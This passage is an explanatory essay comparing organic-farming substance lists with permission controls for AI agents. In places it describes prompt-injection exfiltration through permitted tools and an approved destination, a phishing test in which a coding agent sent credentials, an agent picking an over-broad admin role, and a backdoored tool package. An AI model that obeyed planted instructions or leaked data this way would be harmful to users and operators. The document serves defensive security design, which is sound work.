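The host can check the first three forms using only the call and a fixed rule, but for the fourth it also has to look up a record. The payee, amount and invoice number must match the record, and the invoice must be unpaid and approved by the owner. If the host doesn't check that the invoice is unpaid, the agent can pay it twice.

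Organic rules similarly let farmers use magnesium sulfate on the soil only "with a documented soil deficiency", where the document serves the same purpose as the invoice. Such a condition is only as reliable as the source of the record. If the agent files incoming bills and can also mark them as approved, anyone who can email the shop a convincing bill may be able to get it paid.

The fourth form still relies on the owner's judgement. Someone who persuades the owner to approve a bill for feed that never arrived can get it paid without tricking the agent. The form also doesn't control when the agent pays, so the agent might pay a bill weeks early and leave the shop short of cash.

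The first form is the most dangerous and can also be the easiest to write. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes the permission rules for its SRE Agent, which helps engineers run cloud systems. A rule can name any tool, but it can match arguments only for tools that execute commands. An operator who wanted the last three forms for a payment tool would need either a hook (a custom check that runs before the rules) or settings on the connection to the payment service. Hooks also need care, because if one allows a call, the host carries it out even when a system-wide rule forbids it.

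An entry that matches a command's arguments exactly doesn't always determine what the command does. One of Microsoft's examples permits a single command, written out in full, which applies the settings in a file called deploy.yaml to a group of servers. The effect depends on what the file contains. If the agent can edit the file, it can change what the entry permits without changing the entry, much as a manufacturer can change a product's inert ingredients without changing a label that doesn't name them.

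### General-purpose tools

A shell runs typed commands, and an interpreter runs programs written in a language such as Python. Both take instructions as their main argument, so an entry that permits any command beginning with "python" permits any Python program. That program can delete files, contact a website or start other programs, including ones that a separate rule forbids by name.

Many people write entries like this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026, a share that was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice". If these are all shares of active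 users, as the wording suggests, only about 1.5% of users had written exclusively narrow shell rules.

These figures show what users permitted, but not how much harm followed or where the agents were running. A rule allowing Python is much less dangerous on a machine with no passwords and no network connection than on one that can reach the company's customer records. Still, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule had an allowlist that came close to allowing everything by default.

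Programmers probably choose broad entries to avoid repeated requests for permission. An agent may run dozens of short Python programs in an afternoon, each different from the last, so an entry for one exact program would rarely match again.

Anthropic responded by making auto mode ignore the broadest allow-rules. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each call in place of the user. An allow-rule normally takes effect before the classifier checks the call, so a rule for Python would let any Python program skip the check. The ignored rules stay in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

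An operator can also limit a general-purpose tool by restricting the environment it runs in. Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write within the project's folder but denies it network access by default. Because the agent could work inside these limits without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%. In terms of the formula, the sandbox reduces the harm the worst command can do, though the set of possible commands remains vast.

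Another option is to replace the general tool with several narrow ones. The farm shop's agent doesn't need a shell to look up an order. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can write to a live system. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deleting. But someone has to build each narrow tool, and the agent can't do anything its builders didn't foresee.

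One of the broadest entries on the National List, for processed food, permits "any food grade bacteria, fungi, and other microorganism". A food maker could choose among many organisms under that entry, but all of them would still be food-grade microbes in food. Nothing on the list resembles a shell, which lets an AI agent run many kinds of commands.

### Approved destinations

Operators often restrict an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses. Each entry can permit many actions, because a modern service does many things at one address. The list limits which services the agent can contact, but it may not be as much narrower than shell access as it looks.

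Anthropic learned from an outside report that an approved destination in Claude Cowork could be used to steal files. The agent had to reach Anthropic's own service, so the list of approved destinations included it. The service also stores files for anyone with an account. Instructions hidden in a file led the agent to send some of the user's other files to an attacker's account there. The host allowed the transfer because the destination was on the list.

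Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on where the agent could send data. It now thinks of an approved destination as "a capability grant" that covers every function the agent can reach at that address. The farm shop would make a similar mistake if it listed the feed mill's bank instead of the mill's account number, because the list would also allow payments to any thief who had an account there.

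Anthropic fixed this by making the host reject requests to the service that don't use the session's own credentials. The entry, which had named only a destination, now also has a condition on its arguments, like the second form of the payment entry.

The same question arises when a programmer's agent uploads code. An upload that is routine when it goes to the team's private store may be a leak if it goes to a public one. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. That status can change while the address stays the same, so an operator who approved a private store last month can't assume it is still private.

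### Permission for a purpose

Sometimes two actions differ only in the reason for them. This caused difficulty in Roy's fluid-flow project, where the compiler needed the protected files but the agent had no permission to read them. The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account, so the computer treats access to a protected file the same way whichever one opens it.

None of the controls available to Roy could both express and enforce this rule. The container set the agent's user account and which folders it could see. The permission rules matched command text and file locations, and the sandbox matched locations. Roy could explain what a file was for only in the plain-language instructions, and nothing made the agent follow them. Roy was working as an ordinary user, and someone with full control of the machine could add stronger checks, though the compiler's output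 might still reveal parts of the files.

Exempting the compiler doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can run the compiler and so is partly exempt too. Some compilers will print a source file instead of compiling it, and even an ordinary error message may quote the line that caused it.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule purpose-based access control. Roy takes the term from Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, who described three ways for a system to determine why someone wants access. The system can ask the requester, register each program for a fixed purpose, or infer the purpose from the circumstances. All three are difficult with agents.

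Asking works only if the system can trust the answer. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an exercise in which an employee, tricked by an email, gave Claude Code instructions that looked routine but also told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A check on whether the user wanted the action could not catch this, because the request came from the user.

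Registering a program for one purpose doesn't work for a compiler, which has more than one use. Anthropic's classifier tries to infer the purpose instead. In one case inside the company, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. According to Anthropic, the classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. This kind of judgement can catch problems that no rule about names could express, but it can also be wrong.

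Many organic annotations limit a substance to one purpose, which can be hard for certifiers to verify. Physical facts sometimes help. Farmers may use ethylene gas only to regulate pineapple flowering, so an inspector who finds it on a farm without pineapples has good reason to ask questions. The purpose of copper sulfate in a rice field is harder to determine, since it can kill both algae and tadpole shrimp in the same water. The Board asked in May whether farmers could treat algae one year and shrimp the next. If each purpose has its own 24-month limit, a field could receive copper every year without breaking either limit.

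In other cases a certifier can't confirm that a product contains the listed substance. Farmers may use magnesium oxide only to control the thickness of a clay mixture that goes into humates, a type of soil product. The certifier Oregon Tilth's *Spring 2026 NOSB Meeting Comments* (2026) reports no clients known to use it for this purpose. But 91 clients were using 27 humate products that might contain it, and Oregon Tilth could not fully verify whether the products did because it relied on OMRI's reviews of them.

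One solution is to replace the purpose with something easier to observe. The livestock list permits oxytocin, a hormone that makes the womb contract and helps release milk, for treatment after an animal gives birth. The National Organic Standards Board's *Oxytocin annotation change* (2026) found this unclear because it could allow use at any time after a birth. The Board recommended limiting treatment to the first three days and explicitly forbidding use to increase milk production or release milk. A certifier can compare the treatment and birth dates, but they would not reveal whether a farmer gave the hormone on the second day to get more milk.

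The approved invoice works the same way for the farm shop. The host can't tell whether a payment is for feed, but it can check that the owner approved a bill for that amount from the mill.

Roy's closest equivalent is a broker, a separate user account that holds the protected files and runs the compiler. The agent can submit its code but can't choose how the compiler runs, and the broker filters the output it returns. Roy describes this as an approximation. If the broker reports only whether the code compiled, the agent can't see what to fix, but passing on the error message may reveal a line from a protected file.

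## Permitted items used together or in quantity

A list entry usually covers one use of one item. A grower can still spray a permitted dose of copper every summer until the soil is toxic, and an agent can leak a customer's address through two calls that the allowlist permits individually.

### Copper in the soil

Organic growers spray copper on vines, fruit trees and other crops to control disease. Copper is an element, so it doesn't break down. According to OMRI's *Copper Accumulation*, copper tends to build up in soil after repeated use, especially in orchards and vineyards, and can then damage plants and soil organisms.

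The European Commission's list, as of January 2026, limits total copper use to 28 kilograms per hectare over seven years, an average of 4 kilograms a year. The Commission wanted to limit build-up in the soil while allowing for years when the weather brings more fungal disease. A grower who uses 6 kilograms per hectare in each of two wet years has 16 kilograms left for the other five, or 3.2 a year. The EU has extended its approval of copper compounds to 30 June 2029 because its evaluation is running late, according to Mörsberger of the laboratory group AGROLAB.

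Five copper compounds share a single 28-kilogram limit. This makes sense chemically because, as USDA's *Copper Products (Fixed Coppers and Copper Sulfate)* (2022) explains, they all eventually release copper ions. If each compound had its own limit, a grower could rotate among them and apply 140 kilograms.

The ceiling covers only pesticides, however. The EU list of fertilisers permits composted food and garden waste with up to 70 milligrams of copper per kilogram of dry matter. Spreading ten tonnes of this compost (dry weight) on a hectare each year could add another 0.7 kilograms of copper, which the pesticide total would not include.

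The American list sets no fixed total for copper, and its rice entries rely on soil tests instead. A soil test measures copper from every source, including compost and a previous owner's sprays, but it can detect a problem only after the copper is in the ground.

Some other American limits apply over time. Under the eCFR text, sodium nitrate may supply no more than 20% of a crop's total nitrogen requirement. Laying hens may receive synthetic methionine, an amino acid, at up to 2 pounds per ton of feed, averaged over the life of the flock. A farmer can therefore exceed 2 pounds in some weeks and use less in others, so an inspector can't judge compliance from a single bag of feed.

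### Interactions between inputs

The U.S. Code requires the National Organic Standards Board to assess each substance's potential for "detrimental chemical interactions" with other materials used in organic farming. The Board must also consider effects on the farm ecosystem, including soil organisms, crops and livestock.

The Board makes this assessment when it reviews a substance, and the resulting entry covers only that substance. No entry on the crop list prohibits a substance because the farmer has already used another. A certifier sees all of a farm's planned inputs together but has no list of forbidden combinations to check them against.

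One entry on the livestock list depends on an earlier treatment. Farmers may use the drug tolazoline only to reverse sedation caused by xylazine, another listed drug, and only on a vet's written order. An operator could similarly permit an agent to issue a refund only after a payment from the same customer.

The same two tool calls can be harmless together on one occasion and leak a secret on another, whereas two chemicals that react badly on one farm will usually do so on other farms.

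### A leak made of permitted calls

Suppose the farm shop's owner gets tired of approving replies and moves them to the allowlist, which already includes reading messages and looking up orders. A stranger then emails the shop with a planted instruction to send back the latest customer's address. The data moves in three steps, which form a small graph.

| From | Through | To | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
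| Stranger | Inbox tool | Agent | The planted instruction |
| Order book | Lookup tool | Agent | The customer's name and address |
| Agent | Email tool | Stranger | The same name and address |

The owner approved all three tools but never considered that information could pass from the order book to the stranger. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and can go. The inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it.

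Checking every combination of tools by hand soon becomes impractical. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Order also matters, because an email can leak a looked-up address only if the agent sends it after the lookup, so there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs to check. If an agent makes k calls and may repeat tools, there are n^k possible sequences.

| Tools | Pairs | Ordered pairs | Sets of three | Sequences of five calls |
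|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 120 | 100,000 |
| 32 | 496 | 992 | 4,960 | 33,554,432 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 161,700 | 10,000,000,000 |

These figures exclude the arguments, so an email to a customer and an email to a thief count as the same call. Most of the sequences are harmless or pointless, but researchers have repeatedly found harmful ones in which each call looks harmless by itself.

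### The Rule of Two

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, proposed its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. The operator asks three questions about a session, meaning one continuous run of the agent with a shared memory of what it has read:

- Will the agent process text from people the operator doesn't trust?
- Will it have access to private data or sensitive systems?
- Will it be able to change anything or communicate with the outside world?

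An agent should work unsupervised only if at least one answer is no. If the task requires a yes to all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the operator should have another reliable way to check them.

The questions match the three rows of the farm shop's graph, and removing any row stops the leak. The owner could let the agent read messages and orders but only draft replies, let it answer strangers without access to the order book, or let it send delivery notices from the order book without opening the inbox.

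The rule's main advantage is that the operator's work grows only in proportion to the number of tools. An operator with 100 tools answers 300 questions, three per tool, instead of examining 4,950 pairs. The rule also doesn't depend on the model recognising a planted instruction.

Answers about what a tool can read or send can be wrong. If customers can type delivery notes into the order book, an agent that reads it is reading strangers' text, even if it never opens the inbox. A tool that only fetches web pages can also send data out, because the agent could put a customer's postcode in the web address it requests, and the site's owner would see it.

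Passing the test doesn't make an agent harmless either. An agent with no private data could still obey a stranger and falsely announce on the shop's website that the shop has closed. Many people want an email assistant to read strangers' messages, look things up and reply, so for them the rule mostly means more requests for approval.

### Policies for a whole chain

An operator can also have software combine the tools' permissions. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that attaches a policy to every tool and calculates a single policy for the whole set an agent would use, always taking the strictest value.

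| Part of each tool's policy | Value for the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Most sensitive data it handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest level of any tool |
| Whether its data must stay inside the organisation | Yes, if any tool requires it |
| Parts of the network where it may run | Only those that every tool allows |
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting of each |
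| Maximum length of a session | The shortest of any tool |

The host calculates the level of a chain of tools before any of them runs. Suppose an agent asks for a file reader labelled Confidential and a web tool labelled Public that can send data out. The chain's level is Confidential, and the host rejects any Confidential chain that includes a tool for sending data outside. It also lists the conflicting policies so that someone can correct a wrong label.

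Adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy, so reviewers can focus on what a new tool adds to a chain they have already approved.

The calculation has to cover the full set, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The labels describe what a tool might handle, so a second stage tracks what the agent actually reads. The session starts at Public, rises to the level of the most sensitive item the agent opens, and never falls. In one demonstration, an agent read public documents and product prices, then looked up salaries, which were Confidential and had to stay inside the organisation. When it then tried to upload a file to the cloud, the host blocked the upload and ended the session.

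The host would have done the same if the file had contained only product prices, because the whole session carried the Confidential label. This helps when a model might have mixed salary data into the file, but it also blocks harmless work.

Schneider and colleagues tested the first stage on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool in a chain must have clearance for the chain's most sensitive data. The alternative mode drops that requirement but still stops sensitive data from leaving.

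| Combinations of policies | Total | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in alternative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Sets of three | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

The researchers acknowledge that these percentages depend heavily on how they labelled the tools. They counted combinations, not tasks, so the results don't show how much useful work the system would prevent.

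It would apparently prevent a lot. The email policy can't combine with any other policy in either mode, so the farm shop's agent could not look up an order and then email the customer about it. In another demonstration, an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue, runs a script and posts a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The second stage lets the agent finish, but the first stage, which the researchers tested separately, would reject that chain because the document, database and script tools all carry Confidential labels.

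Schneider and colleagues argue that people can fix a blocked task but can't undo a leak. They suggest splitting long jobs into smaller chains, which is safe only if the data keeps its labels from one chain to the next. Their algorithm accepts a starting level for each chain but defaults to Public. If the first chain saves an extract of customer records and the second opens it without a label, the second is allowed to send it anywhere.

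### Tracking where data came from

A host can be less restrictive if it tracks where each argument of a call came from. It could then block an email containing a customer's address but permit one containing the public price list, even after the agent has read both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built a system that checks every call just before it runs. It works in four steps:

1. The host makes a fixed copy of the call's arguments and compares them with a record of earlier values and their origins.
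2. It looks for paths by which private data or untrusted text could lead to an unsafe effect. It separately checks whether the user's request authorises the effects of the call.
3. It carries out the call, changes it or blocks it.
4. It records the outcome for use in checking later calls.

The permission in the second step comes only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes can widen it. The permission can limit the purpose, arguments, budget and time. If the farm shop's owner asks the agent to tell Mrs Patel when her eggs will arrive, the permission might cover one email to her. If a planted instruction led the agent to copy in a stranger, the email would fail the check.

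Tracking origins this way can also block too much, because the system treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, even a genuine delivery date from the order book. The version that Li and colleagues tested can therefore restore a call that the path check has blocked, if the user's request authorises it. But restoring a call can reopen an unsafe path, so their proof that such paths stay closed applies to a stricter version, which they did not test.

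Across eight sets of security tests and three model families, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most three points. Attackers who adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authority, although that result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

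In a comparison of the components on 1,167 cases, most of the security gain came from checking effects against the user's request. This supports narrow, task-specific permissions more strongly than it supports tracking origins.

It is also easy to lose track of where information came from once it passes through a language model. The system recognises private values in their original form and in a fixed set of encodings, but it can miss paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. For example, an agent might describe a customer as the retired teacher in the blue house beside the church, which may not match any part of the address in the order book.

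### Totals and rates

An agent can also do harm by repeating one permitted call. The farm shop's payment entry capped each payment at 2,000 dollars but still allowed 20 payments that together emptied the account. Surapani and colleagues use the term "aggregation bounds" for limits on such totals. They identify these bounds and enforcement while an agent is running as the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

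Common forms of permission provide no way to limit total use. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. An ordinary OAuth permission might let an agent read files without limiting how many. Surapani and colleagues also describe macaroons, access tokens that can carry conditions such as a time limit or a maximum number of uses. These conditions help only if the service receiving the token can interpret them. Even then, a limit on each token doesn't limit the total, since an agent with two ten-use tokens can make 20 calls.

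The shop could add a rule that payments in any seven days may not exceed 5,000 dollars in total. Before each payment, the host would check that

payments in the previous seven days + the new payment ≤ 5,000 dollars

This limit has the same form as the copper ceiling, but it counts dollars over days instead of kilograms over years. The period should be counted back from each payment. If the allowance instead resets every Monday, an attacker can take 5,000 dollars on Sunday and another 5,000 the next morning. The EU's wording, "over a period of 7 years", could fit either method.

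Actions that draw on the same resource need to share one limit, as with the five copper compounds. If payments, refunds and gift vouchers each have a separate allowance of 5,000 dollars, the shop can lose 15,000 dollars.

A rate limit restricts how many calls an agent can make in a given period, which gives the owner more time to notice a problem. Suppose the shop has 3,000 customers and allows ten emails an hour. An attacker who steals one customer's details per email would need 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, to steal them all. But a single email could hold all 3,000 records, so the host should limit records as well as emails. The EU similarly limits the kilograms of copper that growers apply, whatever the volume of spray.

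Limits also have to persist across sessions. If the host keeps the running total in the agent's session, starting a new session restores the full allowance. An agent that can start helper agents could also gain another allowance with each helper. The host therefore needs to store the total outside any agent's session and attach it to the bank account.

Even a shared total can fail when two agents act at once. Suppose the shop has spent 3,500 dollars of its 5,000-dollar limit and two agents each request a payment of 1,000. If the host checks both requests before recording either, it approves both, and the total reaches 5,500. To prevent this, the host must set the money aside as part of the check and release it if the payment fails.

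A simpler safeguard is to give the agent its own bank account with 5,000 dollars and no overdraft. The balance then limits the loss whatever tool the agent uses, much as a soil test measures copper from any source. The owner has to top up the account manually, though, because an automatic top-up would remove the limit.

An attacker could also try to use up any total. Someone who can't steal from the shop might still get the agent to pay several approved bills early, so that the host refuses the courier's bill when it is due. A larger allowance makes this less likely but raises the maximum the shop can lose.

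Sensitive data is harder to limit across sessions because it has no balance. If the label on a session never expires, an agent that once opened a confidential file can never send anything outside again. If the label disappears when the session ends, the agent can save the data in its notes and send it the next day, unless the notes have their own label.

Counting records doesn't measure what someone could learn from them. One delivery note might reveal that a customer is away until Friday, and another might give the same customer's address. A burglar would need both, and a host that allows ten records a day would allow both because they count as only two.

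## How an item is added to the list and removed from it

The farm shop's owner can add a tool to the agent's allowlist or remove one in a minute. Adding a substance to the National List can take a year or more, according to USDA's *How to File a Petition*, and filing a petition doesn't permit anyone to use the substance in the meantime.

### From petition to regulation

Petitions to USDA are free and must concern a generic substance, not a brand-name product. USDA posts complete petitions online and doesn't accept confidential business information, so petitioners have to describe the manufacturing process in public.

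The National Organic Standards Board's *Policy and Procedures Manual* (2026) sets out the stages that follow.

| Stage | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the petition is complete and eligible | National Organic Program | Not fixed |
| Decide whether it has enough information and whether to order a technical report | Board subcommittee for crops, livestock or handling | 60 days |
| Write the technical report | Contractor or government scientists | Not fixed |
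| Check the report | Subcommittee | 60 days |
| Publish a proposal and take comments | Subcommittee, then the public | About 45 days before the meeting |
| Vote | Full Board of 15 | Two meetings a year |
| Propose a rule, take comments, publish a final rule | USDA | Not fixed |

The fixed periods add up to 165 days if the subcommittee uses all its time. That total excludes the contractor's work, the wait for a meeting and all of USDA's rulemaking.

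The technical report covers a substance's effects on people and the environment. The subcommittee should order a report for any substance that has none or whose last report is more than ten years old. If there isn't enough valid science to judge the substance, the subcommittee can't recommend listing it.

The Act tells the Board to consider seven things:

- harmful chemical interactions with other materials used in organic farming
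- the toxicity of the substance and its breakdown products, and how long they persist
- the likelihood of pollution from manufacture, use, misuse or disposal
- effects on human health
- effects on soil organisms, crops and livestock
- alternative practices and materials
- compatibility with sustainable agriculture

Section 205.600 of the regulation adds six criteria for synthetic substances in processed food. For example, the substance must have no natural source or organic substitute, and it must be essential for handling organic products. Its main use can't be to preserve food or to restore flavour or colour lost in processing.

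A harmless substance can therefore fail the test because something else does the same job. The farm shop's owner could apply the same test to an agent's tools. An agent that can already look up orders gains little from a general database tool, which would bring new risks.

The National Organic Standards Board votes separately on how to classify a substance and whether to list it. At its autumn 2025 meeting, which it rescheduled to January 2026, the Board considered whether to allow products that meet industry compostability standards as ingredients in compost (National Organic Standards Board, 2025). Members voted 13–0 to classify these materials as synthetic and then 13–0 against listing them, so organic farmers still can't put them in compost.

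### Sunset review and the case of cornstarch

Each entry undergoes a sunset review every five years. The review takes two public meetings, with written comments before each. At the first meeting, the subcommittee presents the substance and hears comments. At the second, the full Board votes. USDA then renews the entries that pass, often many at a time. USDA's *National List 2025 Sunset Review Notice Addressing NOSB Recommendations* (2024) renewed 47 substances until 2030.

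The Board still votes on each substance individually. A subcommittee considered group votes, but decided that the time saved didn't justify confusing members or reducing transparency. An owner with dozens of tools to renew faces the same temptation to approve them all with one click.

Native cornstarch shows how long a removal takes. USDA included it in the original rule, and the list took effect in October 2002. In spring 2025, nearly everyone who commented on the latest review of cornstarch supported removal. According to the Organic Trade Association (2025), the subcommittee based its case for removal on findings that there was enough organic cornstarch to meet demand and that organic corn growers needed more buyers, not on any harm cornstarch does.

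In January 2026 the Board voted 7–3, with two abstentions, to remove cornstarch. But a Board vote doesn't change the regulation, and the current list still includes cornstarch about a year and a half after the first comments.

A motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and the Board doesn't count abstentions. Ten votes were cast, so the seven in favour were just enough for removal. If either abstaining member had voted no, removal would have needed eight. At the same meeting, members voted 7–5 in favour of removing colourings made from red cabbage, red radish and saffron. That was short of two-thirds, so all three stayed on the list.

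### The 2013 change

Before September 2013, the Board voted on a motion to renew each substance, and a motion that fell short of two-thirds counted as a recommendation to remove the substance. Those colourings would have lost their votes under that rule. A notice in the Federal Register (2013) replaced the motion to renew with a motion to remove, which also needs two-thirds. If that motion fails, the substance stays.

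| Votes cast | Votes against a substance that were enough to remove it before the change | Votes needed to remove it now |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 |

In January 2026, the Board considered 48 motions to remove a substance and passed one, for cornstarch. If members had voted on renewal instead and taken the same sides, 11 substances would have fallen short of two-thirds: cornstarch, glycerin and nine food colourings. Some members might have voted differently if they had known that a few votes could remove a substance, so 11 is only a rough guide.

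Some people in the industry immediately objected that the change would make bans on certain synthetics much less likely, according to Agri-Pulse's *Organic advocates decry new USDA substance review protocols* (2013). The environmental group Beyond Pesticides argued that anyone who wants to keep a synthetic substance on the list should have to show every five years that it is necessary and harmless. It also said USDA was treating sunset review as merely a petition to remove a substance.

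The grocery co-operative PCC Community Markets made a more pointed accusation in *Reverse changes to organic Sunset Provision*, which quotes a member of the organic programme's staff as saying that materials people wanted to keep weren't getting enough votes: "So, yes, we changed the voting process." This is PCC's account of a conversation, but it fits USDA's public explanation fairly well. USDA said one drawback of the old system was that two-fifths of the votes, or six if all 15 members voted, could remove a synthetic that businesses were using.

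USDA defended the new procedure mainly on the grounds of consistency. McEvoy (2013), who ran the organic programme, pointed out in a memo to the Board, *"Sunset" Review of the National List of Allowed and Prohibited Substances*, that a petition to remove a substance already needed a two-thirds vote. McEvoy also argued that farmers would need time to find alternatives and food makers to change recipes and labels. The new procedure gave the public two chances to comment before the Board's decision.

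The Act doesn't clearly settle the argument. It makes two-thirds of the votes decisive for "any motion", without saying which motion the Board should vote on. USDA can reasonably point out that the sunset clause requires the Board to review a substance, not to approve it again. But since 2013 an entry has been able to stay on the list without anyone winning a vote to keep it, while the fact that entries expire by default suggests that someone should have to make the case for keeping them.

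The current manual keeps the 2013 threshold, but every review now includes a motion to remove the substance, even when the subcommittee expects the motion to fail. Under the original notice, the Board voted only on substances that a subcommittee had proposed to remove. Members now go on record about each substance, which stays on the list if the motion fails.

The two-thirds rule now favours keeping the list as it is. If 12 members vote, a new substance with seven supporters stays off the list, while a listed one with only five supporters stays on. When neither side of the Board has two-thirds, the side that needs it loses, so the choice of motion decides the outcome.

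The farm shop's owner makes the same choice without a vote. Permission to issue refunds can last until the owner cancels it, or it can lapse every three months unless the owner renews it. If the owner is too busy to act, the permission continues under the first rule and ends under the second. Like default deny, automatic lapsing makes more sense for refunds than for reading the public price list.

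### Where tools come from

Developers can publish tools in public registries without anything like a petition, and people can install them the same day. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools in public repositories, or roughly 11,000 a month. At an hour per tool and 2,000 hours a year, one reviewer would need about 89 years to review them all.

Developers are also using AI to write the tools. The share of new servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Meanwhile, tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending email, grew from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein estimated usage from downloads, so those usage figures don't show how often agents called the tools.

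No shop needs to review every tool, just as no farmer needs every substance on the National List. But tools come bundled in servers. The 3,854 servers for which Stein had download figures offered 42,498 tools, about 11 each. An owner who approves a whole server to get one email tool may also admit ten tools that nobody has reviewed.

### Vetting a tool

The obvious place to start is the tool's description, but its developer wrote it. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, built a vetting system that treats the description as a claim to check. It gathers evidence at four levels:

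1. It reads the description and documentation.
2. It records the tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection.
3. It runs the tool with sample inputs and fake outside services, and notes what the tool does.
4. It analyses the source code, where available, for behaviour that the trial runs didn't trigger.

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into simple facts, for example that a tool can run commands or has contacted an address its description doesn't mention. It then applies logical rules to reject the tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. A person can read the rules and see which one led to a rejection.

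Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious versions of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions. One of the malicious tools converted PDF files to text as described but also sent the contents to someone else.

| Evidence available | Harmless tools rejected | Malicious tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
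| Operating-system requests added | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Trial runs added | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Source code added | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

When the system had only the tools' descriptions, it rejected harmless and malicious tools at the same rate, so its decisions were no better than guesses. It did best overall with trial runs, getting 14 of 16 decisions right. When it read the source code, it caught one more malicious tool but also wrongly rejected two harmless ones.

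One of the wrongly rejected tools lets an agent control a computer's terminal. Its source code showed that it could run programs and capture the screen, which is what such a tool is for. Ravindran and Deochake call the rejection defensible under a cautious policy. A malicious terminal tool would have much the same abilities, so a reviewer can't tell from a list of abilities which of the two to trust.

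They also tried two other ways of deciding from the same evidence. A scoring system rejected all eight malicious tools when it had the source code, but also five of the eight harmless ones. A language model with written instructions made as many errors of each kind as the logical rules did.

ToolGuardian never admitted a harmless tool freely at any level of evidence. After the trial runs, all eight harmless tools were in the restricted group, and the two malicious tools it hadn't rejected had received either restrictions or a warning. The restrictions therefore have to protect the user from malicious tools that the vetting missed. If the farm shop admits a PDF converter but blocks its network access, a malicious version can't send the document anywhere. This wouldn't work for an email tool, which needs network access.

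Half the tools in the test were malicious, but the share in a real registry would probably be much smaller. Suppose 100 tools in a registry of 10,000 are malicious, and the error rates from the test with source code still apply. The system would reject about 88 malicious tools and 2,475 harmless ones, so nearly 97% of its rejections would be mistakes. These rates are very uncertain because the test included only eight tools of each kind. Even finding no false rejections after trial runs is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of about 31%.

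Each decision takes little computation. The language model read and wrote fewer than 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, for each tool. Ravindran and Deochake found that most of the work in their system went into writing the rules and exceptions. An operator could therefore vet tools far faster than the Board reviews substances, but someone would first have to decide what the system should reject.

### When an approved tool changes

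A substance that passes the Board's review will be the same compound five years later. A tool can become malicious with its next release.

Postmark sends email on behalf of other businesses. Someone impersonated the company by publishing a package called postmark-mcp, which let AI agents send email through Postmark's service. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor. Koi Security, which discovered the backdoor, reported that the earlier versions worked perfectly and that the backdoor was a single line of code. It sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email an agent sent through the package.

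The harmful version came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. The hidden copies exposed invoices, password-reset links and customer data. People downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before it was taken down.

A reviewer who read every line of the fifteenth version would have found nothing wrong. Checking the publisher would have worked better, because Postmark had never released this tool on npm, the registry where the package appeared. The Board has no equivalent check because it reviews substances regardless of who makes them.

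Damage can also spread much faster than any review. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes another case, involving LiteLLM, software that connects programs to language models. People downloaded compromised versions of it about 47,000 times in the three hours those versions were available.

### Pinning, re-review and expiry

Version pinning means approving one exact release and refusing to run any other. The host usually checks a hash, a short code that is calculated from the tool's files and changes if they do. A shop that had pinned the fifteenth version of postmark-mcp would not have run the sixteenth.

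Pinning doesn't help if the approved release is already malicious. It also blocks security fixes, so a pinned tool can become dangerous as people discover vulnerabilities in it. The pin has to cover the packages the tool depends on too, or an attacker can change one of those instead.

Even a perfect pin only keeps a tool's code from changing. In Anthropic's example, a tool that reads files from GitHub can pass every malware check and still bring in a file containing planted instructions. Users can't pin remote tools at all.

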